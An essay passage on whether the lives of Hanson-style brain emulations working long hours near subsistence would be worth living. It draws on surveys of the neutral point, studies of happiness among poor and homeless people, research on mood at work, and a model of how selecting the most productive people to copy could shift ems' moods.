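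Bryan Caplan replies to pessimists like Benatar that people who find life worse than nothing can end it, and very few do. Perry (2014), in *The Meaning Machine*, points out that this "Free Disposal" argument assumes that people choose what is good for them and are free to choose. Both assumptions are doubtful when people fear death or have others depending on them. Even if both held, the argument would show only that most lives are worth continuing, and Benatar does not deny that many are.

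Perry thinks the ideal number of conscious beings is probably zero. She regards the meaning many people find in hard lives as an illusion that helps them bear their suffering. But if the illusion makes them feel better, a hedonist should count the improvement, whether or not the meaning is real.

### Tännsjö's claim that most lives are barely good

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, a hedonistic utilitarian, is less pessimistic than Benatar. He thinks that most people who can meet their basic needs live only slightly above zero and often dip below it, and that money and possessions rarely lift anyone much higher. He bases this claim more on reflection about ordinary days than on measurement, and uses it to defend the value of very large populations.

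If Tännsjö is right, ems would lose little by being poor, but their lives could easily fall below zero unless they enjoyed work almost as much as leisure. The human in the earlier example, at about +2 a day after the correction, has a life of the kind he describes. Replacing one more hour of leisure with work each day would lower that total by 2.5 points, taking it below zero.

### Hanson and Armstrong on past lives

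Hanson thinks that people who dismiss em lives must also think poorly of most lives so far. He made this argument in an online discussion with Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and AI safety researcher who wanted to avoid the em scenario. Hanson said it sounded as if Armstrong believed that typical animals and typical humans in history had lives not worth living, and that he would prefer they had never existed. Hanson added that Armstrong presumably valued his own life, so he must see people like himself as a rare exception and would naturally be wary of descendants who lived more like his ancestors than like him.

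Armstrong answered that he would prefer those past lives to have been better rather than more numerous. He said he would welcome change in many directions, and would even accept a future without any copy of himself to avoid the em scenario. But he opposed a world with little individual choice, a great deal of death and possibly a lot of pain.

Hanson's charge does not follow from Armstrong's preference. Someone can prefer a world of 1,000 people at +30 a day to one of 10,000 people at +5 and still think that all 10,000 have lives worth living. Ranking such populations is a separate problem from setting the zero point.

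The charge is stronger against a critic who says that em lives would be bad because ems would be poor and work hard. Most humans in history were poor and worked hard, and they also suffered from hunger, disease and the deaths of their children. The critic must either accept that most of those lives were bad or point to something worse in an em's life. Armstrong attempts the second with his worries about choice and death, but he did not say whether he thought typical past lives were worth living. Another participant suggested that a moral theory need only be consistent about the future. The difficulty remains, because our beliefs about past lives are some of the best evidence we have about how similar lives would go.

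It would not be absurd either to accept Hanson's conclusion and say that many past lives were bad. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes Derek Parfit's brief and inconclusive discussion of whether the good in future history would outweigh the suffering. Parfit leaned towards yes because our descendants might make the future very good, but that leaves open whether past lives were good on balance.

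A translator who joined the discussion between Hanson and Armstrong could not tell whether 56 years of life had contained more good than bad. The translator had a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, and did not want to give them up. But if someone proposed creating another person to live the same 56 years, the translator would ask why on earth they wanted to. An informed outsider would have to answer the same question about an em.

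### Surveys of where life stops being worth living

Researchers have tried to find the zero point by asking people where it lies, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Dupret and Plant (2026) collect eight estimates in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*.

| What researchers asked | Respondents | Average zero point |
|---|---|---|
| Where on a ladder from 0 to 10 life is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
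| When life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| Trade-offs between the length and quality of life | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| Which policies to choose, when some save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
| At what level they would prefer being alive to being dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Which policies to choose, when some save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
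| Where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| What level is minimally acceptable for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

Dupret and Plant give an average of 2.82, or 2.58 when weighted by sample size. Neither figure is very reliable. In the weighted average, almost nine-tenths of the weight comes from a single unpublished survey, which supplies both of the rows with 1,800 respondents. The simple average combines answers to different questions and would be about 1.9 without the two highest estimates.

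The effect of the wording is clearest in the Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, the pilot study that produced the figures of 1.26 and 5.30. People can evidently be dissatisfied with their lives, rating them 3 or 4, without thinking they would be as well off dead. The institute treats these results as a test of its methods, not as definitive answers.

Questions about death probably also set the zero too low for deciding whether to create an em, because a life can be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. Asking about non-existence should help, but it raised the average only from 2.39 to 2.54. Perhaps the difference between starting and continuing matters little to most people, or perhaps respondents did not notice it. The German Socio-Economic Panel (2022) included a more direct question about the level of satisfaction at which people would rate their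 lives in general as "not worth living", but Dupret and Plant's list includes no result from it.

The estimate of 2.00 has been the most influential, because the British government cites it in guidance on valuing well-being. It comes from an unpublished study in which people traded years of life against quality of life. If someone values ten years at one level the same as five years at a much better one, a year at the lower level is worth half as much. The zero point is the level at which an extra year is worth nothing.

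The philosopher William MacAskill used this estimate in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), but the book's *End Notes* list serious problems with it. About half of the respondents gave answers implying that no level on the ladder was below neutral, while a significant minority treated life at the bottom as infinitely bad. Interviews with ten people in another part of the study showed that some had misunderstood the question. An average of 2 may therefore describe the views of very few respondents.

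About 5 per cent of the world's population rate their lives at 0 or 1, and another 5 per cent at 2. If the zero point is at 2, the first group is below it and the second is exactly on it. If the zero point is at 5, many more people have lives that are bad on balance. These comparisons are rough, because the people who located the zero point were not the people who rated their lives, and people in different countries may use the scale differently.

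Dupret and Plant argue that, for a hedonist, the natural zero on a happiness scale is 5, where a person is neither happy nor unhappy. On a life satisfaction scale, individuals may be entitled to decide for themselves when their lives stop being worth living. Dupret and Plant suggest that the two approaches could be consistent if someone with a life satisfaction of about 2 would expect to be, on average, neither happy nor unhappy. If so, a satisfaction score of 2 would correspond to zero in the example worker's hourly scores. Researchers could test this by recording how people who rate their lives at 2 feel from hour to hour.

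The zero point also affects how charities compare saving lives with improving them. In Dupret and Plant's example, someone whose life is saved lives another 30 years at 7 out of 10. With zero at 5, the benefit is (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 points. With zero at 2, it is 150 points, although the person's life is the same. Dupret and Plant recommend that analysts show results for several zero points instead of relying on one.

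People may also disagree about where zero lies in ways that better wording cannot resolve. Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016) reports a survey of 1,090 people, most of whom had heard of it on social media. Respondents said, for example, whether they would prefer oblivion to spending the rest of their lives as a McDonald's cashier, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, had noticed that he and others disagreed about suffering and oblivion even on points he had expected to be self-evident. He predicted that happier people would be more willing to accept suffering, because they think life is generally excellent and so would lose more by giving it up. If he is right, the energetic people whom employers would most like to copy may set zero lower than most of us would.

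### Hours people would rather skip

Asking people about single hours avoids some of these problems. Matthew Killingsworth and two other psychologists contacted 8,500 people at random times of day and asked what they were doing and how long it would last. They also asked whether people would skip to the end of the activity if doing so had no negative consequences. Someone who skipped making tea, for example, would still have the tea. On average, people chose to skip about 40 per cent of their waking hours, according to critter.blog's *40% of the average life isn’t worth living* (2022), which takes the figure from MacAskill's book. The study was unpublished when MacAskill described it.

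The blog's title is an overstatement. Choosing to skip an hour suggests that the hour is below zero, but not how far below. If the 6.4 skipped hours of a 16-hour day felt like −1 each and the other 9.6 felt like +2 each, the day would total +12.8. Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, reports from the same book that the researchers also made comparisons to find out who would want to skip their entire lives, and that about 12 per cent of people would.

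People might also skip an hour out of impatience. MacAskill gives the example of someone skipping a pleasant car journey to a theme park because the park will be better still. This is an easy mistake to make, but they would lose the journey and gain nothing. He gives two reasons to think impatience does not explain the results. In a smaller study, people looked back over their day, when there was nothing left to be impatient for, and skipped a similar amount. Happier people also skipped less, but if people were only comparing each activity with the next, happy and unhappy people should skip about equally often.

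These are good reasons to think the answers partly reflect whether an hour is worth having. They do not show that people set the zero point correctly. People may remember a dull afternoon as worse than it was, and happier people may simply be more patient.

Ems could come close to actually skipping an hour. An em that disliked a task could have a spur do it and never experience the work. But the spur would experience it, so the unpleasant hours would still exist.

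### Asking people whether their lives are good

MacAskill's book also reports surveys that asked people directly about their happiness and suffering. Among Americans, 40 per cent said their lives contained more happiness than suffering, 16 per cent said more suffering, and 44 per cent said the two were about even. Nine per cent wished they had never been born, and a survey in India had similar results. If the same Americans answered both questions, at least 7 per cent reported more suffering than happiness but did not wish they had never been born. Their lives would fall below the zero point if it were based on feelings, but might not if it were based on whether people endorse their own lives.

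Alexander infers from all these studies that about 10 per cent of people have lives that are bad on balance. The methods agree, which gives some support to that estimate, but they all depend on people's judgements of their own lives, so one bias could distort every result in the same direction. The estimate is especially fragile because, if the 44 per cent who said "even" overrate their lives only slightly, most Americans' lives are below zero.

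Other studies of daily feelings look more encouraging. In one, which MacAskill discusses in the notes to What We Owe The Future, 74 per cent of respondents had more positive than negative feelings on the previous day, and 18 per cent had more negative ones. But the researchers measured this by comparing the share of yes answers to two questions about smiling and enjoyment with the share of yes answers to four questions about worry, sadness, depression and anger. They did not ask how strong the feelings were, so a laugh could count for as much as a day of depression.

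Writers also disagree about whether an even balance of happiness and suffering is neutral. According to MacAskill, *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) found that people thought it as good to create a happy person as it was bad to create an unhappy one. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* replies that people in the same study also thought, on average, that a life needs considerably more happiness than suffering to be worthwhile, even when the two are equally intense. By that standard, the 44 per cent would be below zero too.

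Most people do not regret having been born, and few give their lives the lowest ratings, so it is reasonable to think that a typical human life today is above zero. But the evidence does not show that it is far above. That is a problem for judging ems' lives, because small differences in how work feels change how far off the zero point can be before a life that seems good is not. If work rates +0.5 an hour, the example worker's day is still good as long as the error is below 1.4 points. If work rates −1 an hour, the day totals +8, and an error of half a point would cancel it.

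## Using the lives of the poor as evidence

Most people who have ever lived were poor, and Hanson uses their lives to argue that low pay need not make ems miserable. In a blog post, "Lift Up Your Eyes", he answers readers who ask why trillions of ems on near-subsistence wages do not horrify him. He had argued in an earlier post, "Poor Folks Do Smile", that poor people's lives usually hold plenty of joy and satisfaction, though less than rich people's. He concludes that most lives in poor societies are well worth living.

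Hanson recommends a documentary, *Lift Up*, in which a crew spent five days in Haiti filming children at play and people smiling as they remembered their dead. This is weak evidence, because five days of filming cannot show how people feel when they are alone, ill or at work. He later added a list of the world's five happiest nations: Nigeria, Mexico, Venezuela, El Salvador and Puerto Rico. None of them is in the top ten of the *World Happiness Report 2026*, where Finland comes first and Costa Rica fourth. Mexico is 12th and El Salvador 37th, according to the website Mappr. The polling company Gallup lists Venezuela among eight countries whose scores have fallen by more than a point in 20 years. The bottom five countries are Afghanistan, Sierra Leone, Malawi, Zimbabwe and Botswana, according to DW's *Finland tops happiness index*.

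The two lists probably measure different things. Hanson's seems to come from a survey that asked people how happy they were, whereas the 2026 ranking uses only people's evaluations of their lives, not their emotions, as Scientific American notes. The newer ranking therefore doesn't refute the older one, but anyone who cites Hanson's five countries as the world's happiest should now say which question the survey asked. The newer ranking still supports a weaker version of his point, since Costa Rica and Mexico both rank above the much richer United States.

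### Satisfaction and mood in Calcutta

The psychologists Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener have studied people far poorer than the average Mexican. For *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001), they interviewed 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slum housing, worked in brothels or slept on the streets. The interviewees' average life satisfaction was 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 3, slightly below neutral, compared with 2.43 among students at Calcutta University, according to figures quoted in the blog post *Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012). They were more satisfied with particular parts of their lives, such as food (2.55), family (2.50) and even income (2.12). They also described hardships. Of the 73 who recalled recent good and bad events, 20 mentioned poor health and 10 mentioned a death among friends or relatives within the year, according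 to another post on the same blog, *How can the slumdwellers, prostitutes and homeless people of the poorest place*.

Biswas-Diener and Diener (2006), in *The Subjective Well-Being of the Homeless, and Lessons for Happiness*, compared pavement dwellers in Calcutta with homeless people in Fresno, California, and in a self-governing tent camp in Portland, Oregon. They also asked people how often they had felt various emotions in the past month, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The last two rows of the table are simple averages of their figures.

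| | Calcutta | Portland | Fresno |
|---|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 67 | 41 | 78 |
| Monthly income, including benefits | $24 | $270 | $358 |
| Life satisfaction (5 to 35, neutral 20) | 22.2 | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| Satisfaction with income (1 to 7) | 3.75 | 2.41 | 2.68 |
| Satisfaction with family (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Joy and affection | 3.87 | 4.29 | 4.45 |
| Anger, sadness, guilt and worry | 4.11 | 3.63 | 3.98 |

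The Calcutta group was the most satisfied with life, but it was also the only group in which unpleasant emotions were more frequent than pleasant ones.

Satisfaction and mood can differ like this because people who rate their lives compare them with some standard, such as their neighbours' lives or their own expectations. The Calcutta group earned less than a tenth as much as either American group, yet was less dissatisfied with its income. Low expectations can raise a rating without making an afternoon of pulling a rickshaw less tiring. People may also give great weight to things that take up little of their time, such as pride in having kept a family together. Conversely, some people whose days are pleasant rate their lives poorly because they had hoped for more.

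If we should judge a life mainly by how it feels, the emotion scores matter more than the satisfaction scores, and they are much less favourable to Hanson. But they are rough, since they measure only how often people felt an emotion, and frequent worry can be mild. The differences in emotion between the three groups, taken together, were also only marginally significant. The emotion scores are a reason to distrust the satisfaction scores, but they do not establish that the pavement dwellers' lives were bad.

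### Communities with little money

*High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) gives Hanson stronger support. It reports a survey of 2,966 people at 19 sites, mostly in Indigenous or other rural communities that live by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. Only 64 per cent of households received any cash during the study. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, ranging from 5.1 among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, to 8.6 in the western highlands of Guatemala. In the Gallup data the paper uses for comparison, no country with a GDP per person below $4,500 averaged more than 5.5, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7.

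Part of this contrast comes from the wording of the questions. Gallup asks people to place themselves on a ladder between the worst and best possible life for them, which may make them think about wealth. Galbraith and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were, as does the World Values Survey, another international poll. In countries that both polls cover, recent answers to the satisfaction question were about a point higher than answers to Gallup's, and they were not significantly linked to national income. Subtracting a full point from each of the 19 sites' scores would still leave an average of 5.8, with four sites above 7.

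Richer households in these communities were somewhat more satisfied, but household wealth explained only about 5 per cent of the differences in satisfaction between individuals. Wealth and village together explained 35 per cent. Something about the villages other than their average wealth evidently mattered a great deal, and Galbraith and colleagues suggest it may have been social support, trust or contact with nature.

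These people were also less poor than their cash incomes suggest. Galbraith and colleagues cite an earlier study of 33 similar communities, where cash from wages and business came to about $593 per adult a year, but total income was about $2,174 including crops, livestock and forest products. An em can't grow or gather what it needs, so its wage must cover everything it uses.

Other results are less cheerful. *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, found satisfaction only slightly above neutral, and warned that cultures differ in how people express happiness. In Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017), Max Roser used Gallup data from 2006 to 2008 to show that people in poorer countries tend to be less satisfied with their standard of living. He concluded that people in poverty do not share the romantic view of it. This is a fair warning,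 but his chart covers only satisfaction with living standards, and people can be much happier with other parts of their lives. The Calcutta pavement dwellers rated their housing at 2.38 out of 7 and their families at 5.93.

None of these surveys recorded people's moods from hour to hour. The best-known research on income and mood concerns people with far more money. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton concluded in 2010 that high income improves people's evaluations of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Killingsworth found in 2021 that experienced well-being keeps rising with income above $75,000 a year. Even if Killingsworth is right, we cannot simply extend his trend down to an em's wage. Money may improve a human's mood by buying better food, a quieter home or freedom from debt, and an em would already have some of these.

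### What makes poor people happy or unhappy

An outsider who hears "subsistence wage" may picture hunger and a leaking roof, and infer that life must feel bad to anyone with so little money. Kahneman and David Schkade call this kind of mistake a focusing illusion, in which people judge someone else's whole life by one conspicuous feature. Hanson's readers may be making the same mistake about ems.

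The opposite mistake is to infer from reports of poor people smiling that their lives are good. Repeated hardship tends to make people less resilient, but many believe that hardship hurts poor people less than it hurts others. Nathan Cheek, whose research is described in Princeton Alumni Weekly, calls this belief the thick-skin bias and suspects that it is widespread because it seems to flatter the poor.

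To avoid both mistakes, we have to ask what causes the misery or the cheerfulness, and whether those causes would be present in ems' lives. In Outlook India's *It's Bliss In Belgachia*, Biswas-Diener describes Kalpana, who lived on a pavement in north Calcutta and earned 200 rupees a week as a cleaner. She had lost two children to malnutrition, and she worried about the monsoon and eviction by the police. By his measures, she was not unhappy. He also met Krishna, a taxi driver who had given up a rented room because he was lonely and afraid of thieves, and now slept on the street beside other drivers. Biswas-Diener thinks that family and community protect India's poor from some of the effects of poverty.

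In comfortable virtual surroundings, an em would escape hunger, cold, losing children to starvation and most of Kalpana's other troubles, but it could still face eviction because it must pay for its hardware. One participant in *Superintelligence 18* thought the benefits of comfort would soon level off. Another added that ems who cared about luxury enough to be distracted by it would lose out to ems who ignored it. Hanson replied that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. That seems right, but it's unclear how much happier luxury makes someone who barely notices it.

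It is less clear whether an em would have Kalpana's consolations. Copies start as adults, so few ems would need to raise children, and long hours would leave less time for other people. But Hanson's ems still have friends, lovers and fellow clan members. Biswas-Diener and Diener found that pavement dwellers who shared their space with more people were more satisfied, which suggests that sharing space with many others might suit poor ems too. Their evidence about relationships is not entirely consistent, because they write that the Calcutta group reported more affection than the Americans, but their figures show less, at 3.65 compared with 4.62 in Portland and 4.68 in Fresno.

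Low expectations might not carry over to ems either. The first ems would remember being unusually successful humans, so a subsistence wage could feel like a step down. The feeling would probably fade after decades among ems who were just as poor. Poverty would also carry little shame, since nearly everyone would be poor. Biswas-Diener and Diener suggest that a similar lack of stigma helps the homeless in Calcutta.

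### Little slack and few ways out

Poverty also affects how people think. The psychologist Eldar Shafir argues that money worries use up mental resources, and that poor people have no spare money, so an unexpected bill forces them to give up something essential. An em might have to give up some of its own running time.

An em's slack depends on its margin above subsistence. If the example worker is paid 10 per cent above its running cost and saves all of the surplus, it needs 300 subjective days to save enough for 30 days without work. At 1 per cent, it needs 3,000 days, or more than eight years. It could run more slowly while it looked for a job, which would make its savings last longer in calendar time but would not give it more days of experience. Its clan could insure it against bad luck that affects one copy at a time, but the insurance would fail if demand for lawyers collapsed, because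 thousands of copies of the same lawyer would lose their jobs at once.

This insecurity leads some people to compare poor ems with slaves, a comparison Hanson rejects. In *Superintelligence 18*, a participant asked him how the poor differ from slaves, since the poor can rarely travel, must survive by doing work they hate for other people, and have sometimes had worse housing than slaves. Hanson answered that poverty does not require anyone to work for others, and that most poor people in history were not employees.

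His answer is true of a peasant who grows her own food, but it applies less well to ems, most of whom would have to sell their labour because they could not produce their own electricity. The freedom to change employers is a better ground for the distinction. It could protect an em from abuse, but if every employer demands long hours, an em that owns itself may have no realistic way to work less, even if its life is otherwise nothing like a slave's.

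### Farmers, foragers and professionals

The past poor whom Hanson has in mind were mostly farmers. Like an em, a subsistence farmer works long hours with little margin for error, but the two differ in almost everything physical. Surveys of living farmers probably also make past farmers' lives look better than they were. In the foraging societies reviewed in Karnofsky's *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, roughly 35 per cent of children died before the age of 15, whereas no country today loses more than 15 per cent. Karnofsky thinks life probably became even worse just after farming began. Surveys of adults also leave out people who died in childhood, whose lives were the shortest and often the hardest.

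Foragers provide even less certain evidence. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* cites reports of high well-being among Inuit, Maasai and Amish communities, but notes that data on traditional societies are scarce. Karnofsky found no systematic evidence about the well-being of people before agriculture. Even foragers' working hours are disputed. An early estimate that the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa worked 12 to 19 hours a week counted only time spent finding food in the bush. With work done in camp included, the total is well over 40. The Ache of Paraguay work nearly 70 hours a week, about as many as the example worker.

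In most respects, an em's daily life is closer to that of a modern professional on low pay, such as a skilled lawyer whose rent in an expensive city takes nearly all of her salary. Both do mental work for clients or employers, in comfort and good health, with little money left over. But the lawyer can move somewhere cheaper or take an easier job, and going broke would not end her existence. In that respect, the em is more like a farmer who is one bad harvest away from ruin.

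The choice of comparison changes the estimate. Suppose a farmer works 10 hours a day at +0.5 an hour, spends 6 hours with family and neighbours at +3 an hour, and loses 10 points on an average day to hunger, illness and grief. These scores and the changes in the table are invented.

| Case | Each hour of work | Each hour of leisure | Hardship | Day's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | +0.5 | +3 | −10 | +13 |
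| Em with the same work and company | +0.5 | +3 | 0 | +23 |
| Em that enjoys leisure half as much | +0.5 | +1.5 | 0 | +14 |
| The same em, with more intense work | −1 | +1.5 | 0 | −1 |

Whether someone expects an em to be better or worse off depends on whose life they start from. Removing the farmer's hardship raises the total from +13 to +23, while a longer week lowers it to the same +23 from the average of about +34 for a professional with the same hourly feelings and a 40-hour week. Losing half the pleasure of leisure would cancel nearly all of the em's gain over the farmer, and more intense work could then push the day below zero.

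A professional is a better starting point than a poor farmer for estimating how happy an em would be. She already has the comfort and health that an em would have, so we don't have to guess how much hunger and illness reduce the farmer's happiness. Surveys show that people with low incomes can be satisfied with their lives, but they tell us much less about how a well-fed lawyer would feel in the seventieth hour of her working week.

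## Estimating how constant work would feel to workers selected for it

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns against judging em lives by how much most people would hate working 70 hours a week for decades. Employers would choose whom to copy, and they could pick people who like such a schedule far more than most of us would. Bostrom thinks that how ems would feel depends on which moods are most productive.

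His reason is that whoever owned the ems could set their moods directly, through "the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery", and would choose whatever paid best. Hanson's baseline allows only small tweaks, so employers would get the moods they wanted mainly by selecting the right people. Their choice of mood matters a great deal to the example worker, whose day turns bad if an hour of work feels worse than −1.8.

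### How people feel at work today

Bostrom considers it "moderately more relevant" to ask how humans feel during working hours, but the figures he gives cover life in general, including evenings and weekends. People around the world rate their happiness at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4. When researchers ask how often people have recently felt various good and bad emotions, the balance comes to about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. Both results suggest that people are fairly happy overall.

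In *Are You Happy While You Work?*, Bryson and MacKerron (2013) used data from Mappiness, a smartphone app that asked people in the UK at random moments how they felt and what they were doing. It had collected more than a million responses since August 2010. Paid work ranked below all 39 other activities except being ill in bed. The average participant responded about 60 times, according to their London School of Economics blog post, so they could compare the same person at work and away from it. This means the result isn't due to less happy people working more. After adjusting for other circumstances, they found that working made people 7 to 8 per cent less happy than not working, and reduced how relaxed they felt by slightly more.

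They note that Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues found much the same in the United States. For that study, *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004), 909 employed women reconstructed the previous day and reported how they had felt during each part of it.

Work can rank near the bottom and still be pleasant. On a scale from 0 to 100 with 50 as neutral, the example worker's leisure, at +3, would score 65. A fall of 7.5 per cent takes that to about 60, which is +2 on the scale from −10 to +10. This conversion is rough and depends on 50 really being neutral, but it suggests that +0.5 is not an especially generous score for an hour of ordinary work. Most of the people in these studies presumably worked much shorter weeks than an em would, so their averages are weak evidence of how they would feel in the seventieth hour of a week twice as long.

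Bostrom imagines ems free of aches and bad smells, working in mountaintop palaces or beside a lagoon. But better surroundings might not make work itself much less unpleasant. In the smartphone data, people were less happy when working even if they combined work with something they enjoyed. LSE's *Are you happy while you work* reports that this was still true after the researchers allowed for how relaxed people felt. Bryson and MacKerron conclude that people would simply rather be doing something else. If they are right, workers without that preference would escape much of the displeasure, and employers would look for such workers.

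### Copying people who love their jobs

Hanson expects employers to find workers suited to constant work. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says that most of the people we respect and celebrate tend to be workaholics, and that he cannot believe most of us would see no value in ems like them. He was answering Scott Alexander, who had predicted that stimulants and the suppression of sexual desire would produce workers who thought only about the task in front of them. Hanson used Alexander as a counterexample. Alexander wrote long, careful essays while working full time in a demanding job as a psychiatrist, so Hanson argued that an em economy would want many copies of him "pretty much just as he is".

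Hanson also doubts that single-minded workers would be the most productive. Workers get more done if they take breaks, and the benefit does not seem to depend much on how motivated they are. Workers whose minds wander make slower progress on their task but may notice a problem or an opportunity that nobody was looking for. People who focus only on their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex help people form.

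Overcoming Bias' *Play Will Persist* makes a similar case for games, jokes and music. Foragers and farmers played a lot although most lived near subsistence, and many animals play a lot too. Young animals use an estimated 2 to 15 per cent of their daily energy on play, and it can be dangerous. A researcher who watched sea lions attack 102 seal pups found that 22 of the 26 killed had been playing just beforehand. Hanson infers that anything so common that takes this much energy and risk must be useful, perhaps because it lets animals practise skills and learn whom to trust.

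This is a good argument that long-lived ems would play, but it applies less well to spurs. A spur wakes with its skills already practised and its friendships already formed, and nobody will benefit later from what it learns in a game. Hanson adds that animals stop playing when they are starving or under severe stress, so the argument also assumes that em life is not too harsh. In *Work, Play Extremes*, on Overcoming Bias, he grants that play is often more fun than work and says he is "not thrilled" to foresee a world that is mostly work, though a world that was mostly play would worry him more.

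People can also work very hard without enjoying it. In a commentary for Fortune (2015), the psychologist Adrian Furnham separates enthusiasts, who work because they want to, from addicts, who work because they feel they have to. His informed opinion is that happy, well-adjusted workaholics exist but are rather rare. *The Economics of Workaholism* treats overwork as an addiction like smoking or drinking, and finds evidence in two American surveys that highly educated people with high incomes are prone to it when deciding whether to retire. Those are the people employers would most want to copy. Neither source measured how workaholics feel from hour to hour, but both give some reason to worry that the copied workers would be driven by something closer to craving than to pleasure.

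Copying might also take away a workaholic's pleasure in work. A reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that many workaholics are trying to rise above other people, which would be hard for an em among a vast number of its own copies. An employer might do better with someone who likes the work less but doesn't mind being nothing special. If so, an em who loves solving legal problems should be about as happy as its original, but one who loves being the best lawyer in the city could be much less happy.

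Another reader described how an employer could keep ems eager. An em spends a month in a simulated paradise and three weeks with a motivational trainer, then saves a copy of itself. Each new job goes to a fresh run of that copy, which always starts rested and excited. This plan would suit spurs, so an average over a human's working week, which includes hours when the human is tired, may underrate how good work would feel to them. The reader was unsure the plan would work, because the copy might lose its enthusiasm on realising that it would be shut down when the job was done.

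### Whether cheerful workers produce more

If cheerful people do better work, employers who care only about output will end up copying cheerful people. Bostrom was not sure that they do. He suggested that joyful workers might be more prone to creative leaps and flights of fancy, which most employers might not want, and that the best attitude for most jobs might be a "sullen or anxious fixation" on avoiding mistakes. He offered this only as a possibility that nobody could rule out.

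Later studies give some evidence that cheerfulness makes people more productive. The economists Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi raised some participants' mood, for example by showing them a comedy clip, and then paid them to add up numbers under time pressure. The happier participants got more sums right. Clement Bellet, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and George Ward followed telephone sales staff at British Telecom, who made more sales in weeks when they felt happier. The researchers used the weather outside the call centres, which affected the staff's mood, to argue that happiness caused the extra sales.

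Gloom might have helped with dull, exacting work like adding up numbers, so the first result counts against Bostrom's darker suggestion. The sales result is less informative because customers can hear a seller's mood. But both studies examine the effect of improving a worker's mood, while an employer choosing whom to copy cares about differences between people. An anxious perfectionist may work better on her good days, but still produce more than a contented colleague even on her bad days.

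Bostrom also considers an argument from evolution, which he finds weak. If people have been at least moderately happy in most times and places, perhaps moderate happiness helps minds like ours to function and would help ems too. He objects that a mood that suited hunter-gatherers on the savannah may not suit modified ems in virtual offices. Cheerfulness may even have spread mainly as a signal, because cheerful people seem healthy, well liked and confident of the future, which makes them more popular. In that case humans may be happier than their work requires, and employers would gain nothing by preserving the extra happiness in ems.

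In his earlier paper, Bostrom suggested that such signals might matter less in future because auditing firms could inspect a mind directly and certify its qualities. Similarly, trusted team-mates among Hanson's ems could read the surface of one another's minds, so they would not need to infer competence from a cheerful manner. But if they preferred happy company for its own sake, a fake smile would no longer satisfy them, and an employer putting together a team would have a reason to copy people who really were cheerful.

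### How far selection could shift mood at work

A small link between productivity and mood could matter a great deal, because the selection would be so extreme. Suppose employers copy the 1,000 most productive of 8 billion people, which is one person in 8 million. If productivity follows a bell curve, those 1,000 are on average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and about two-thirds of people are within one of them from the average.)

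Let *r* be the correlation between productivity and mood at work across people. It runs from −1, when the most productive are always the least happy, to +1, when they are always the happiest. If the relation is a straight line, the mood of the chosen 1,000 differs from the human average by 5.3*r* standard deviations. With invented figures of +0.5 for an average hour of work and 2 points for a standard deviation of mood, and with leisure fixed at +3 an hour:

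- An hour of work = 0.5 + 2 × 5.3*r* = 0.5 + 10.6*r*
- The whole day = 10 × (0.5 + 10.6*r*) + 6 × 3 = 23 + 106*r*

The day turns negative only if *r* is below about −0.22. The last column of the table allows for the fact that some of the 1,000 would enjoy their work much more than others.

| *r* | Average hour of work | Average day | Share of the 1,000 with bad days |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +3.7 | +55 | under 1% |
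| +0.1 | +1.6 | +34 | 5% |
| 0 | +0.5 | +23 | 13% |
| −0.1 | −0.6 | +12 | 27% |
| −0.2 | −1.6 | +2 | 46% |
| −0.3 | −2.7 | −9 | 68% |

A correlation of −0.22 is weak. Differences in productivity would account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's mood at work, and few managers would notice the link in an office of 50. But selecting one person in 8 million for productivity would lower expected mood by more than one standard deviation. Selection magnifies weak positive correlations in the same way. With a correlation of +0.1, the average day would still be above the zero point even if that point had been set 2.1 points too low. The margin is 1.4 points with no correlation and 0.8 points with a correlation of −0.1.

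Even if productivity and mood were unrelated, about one in eight of the people copied would have bad days. The share of ems with bad days could be much larger or smaller, because some people would be copied far more than others. For example, there might be a billion copies of the world's best accountant, even if she were miserable.

Weaker selection would make the workers' moods more like those of ordinary people. If only 10 million people volunteered for scanning, and they were otherwise typical, the best 1,000 would average about 4 standard deviations above the mean, and *r* would have to fall to −0.29 before the average day turned bad. Employers' mistakes would also weaken selection. If their measure of productivity correlated at only 0.7 with actual productivity, and the errors were unrelated to mood, the threshold would be about −0.31 with all 8 billion people to choose from.

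The experiments on mood and output give some reason to expect a positive *r*. So does the length of an em's week, because someone who is miserable by the sixtieth hour will probably slow down. But a straight-line relationship is a large assumption. Only about one person in 740 is even 3 standard deviations above average, so a correlation measured among ordinary workers comes almost entirely from people unlike those whom employers would copy.

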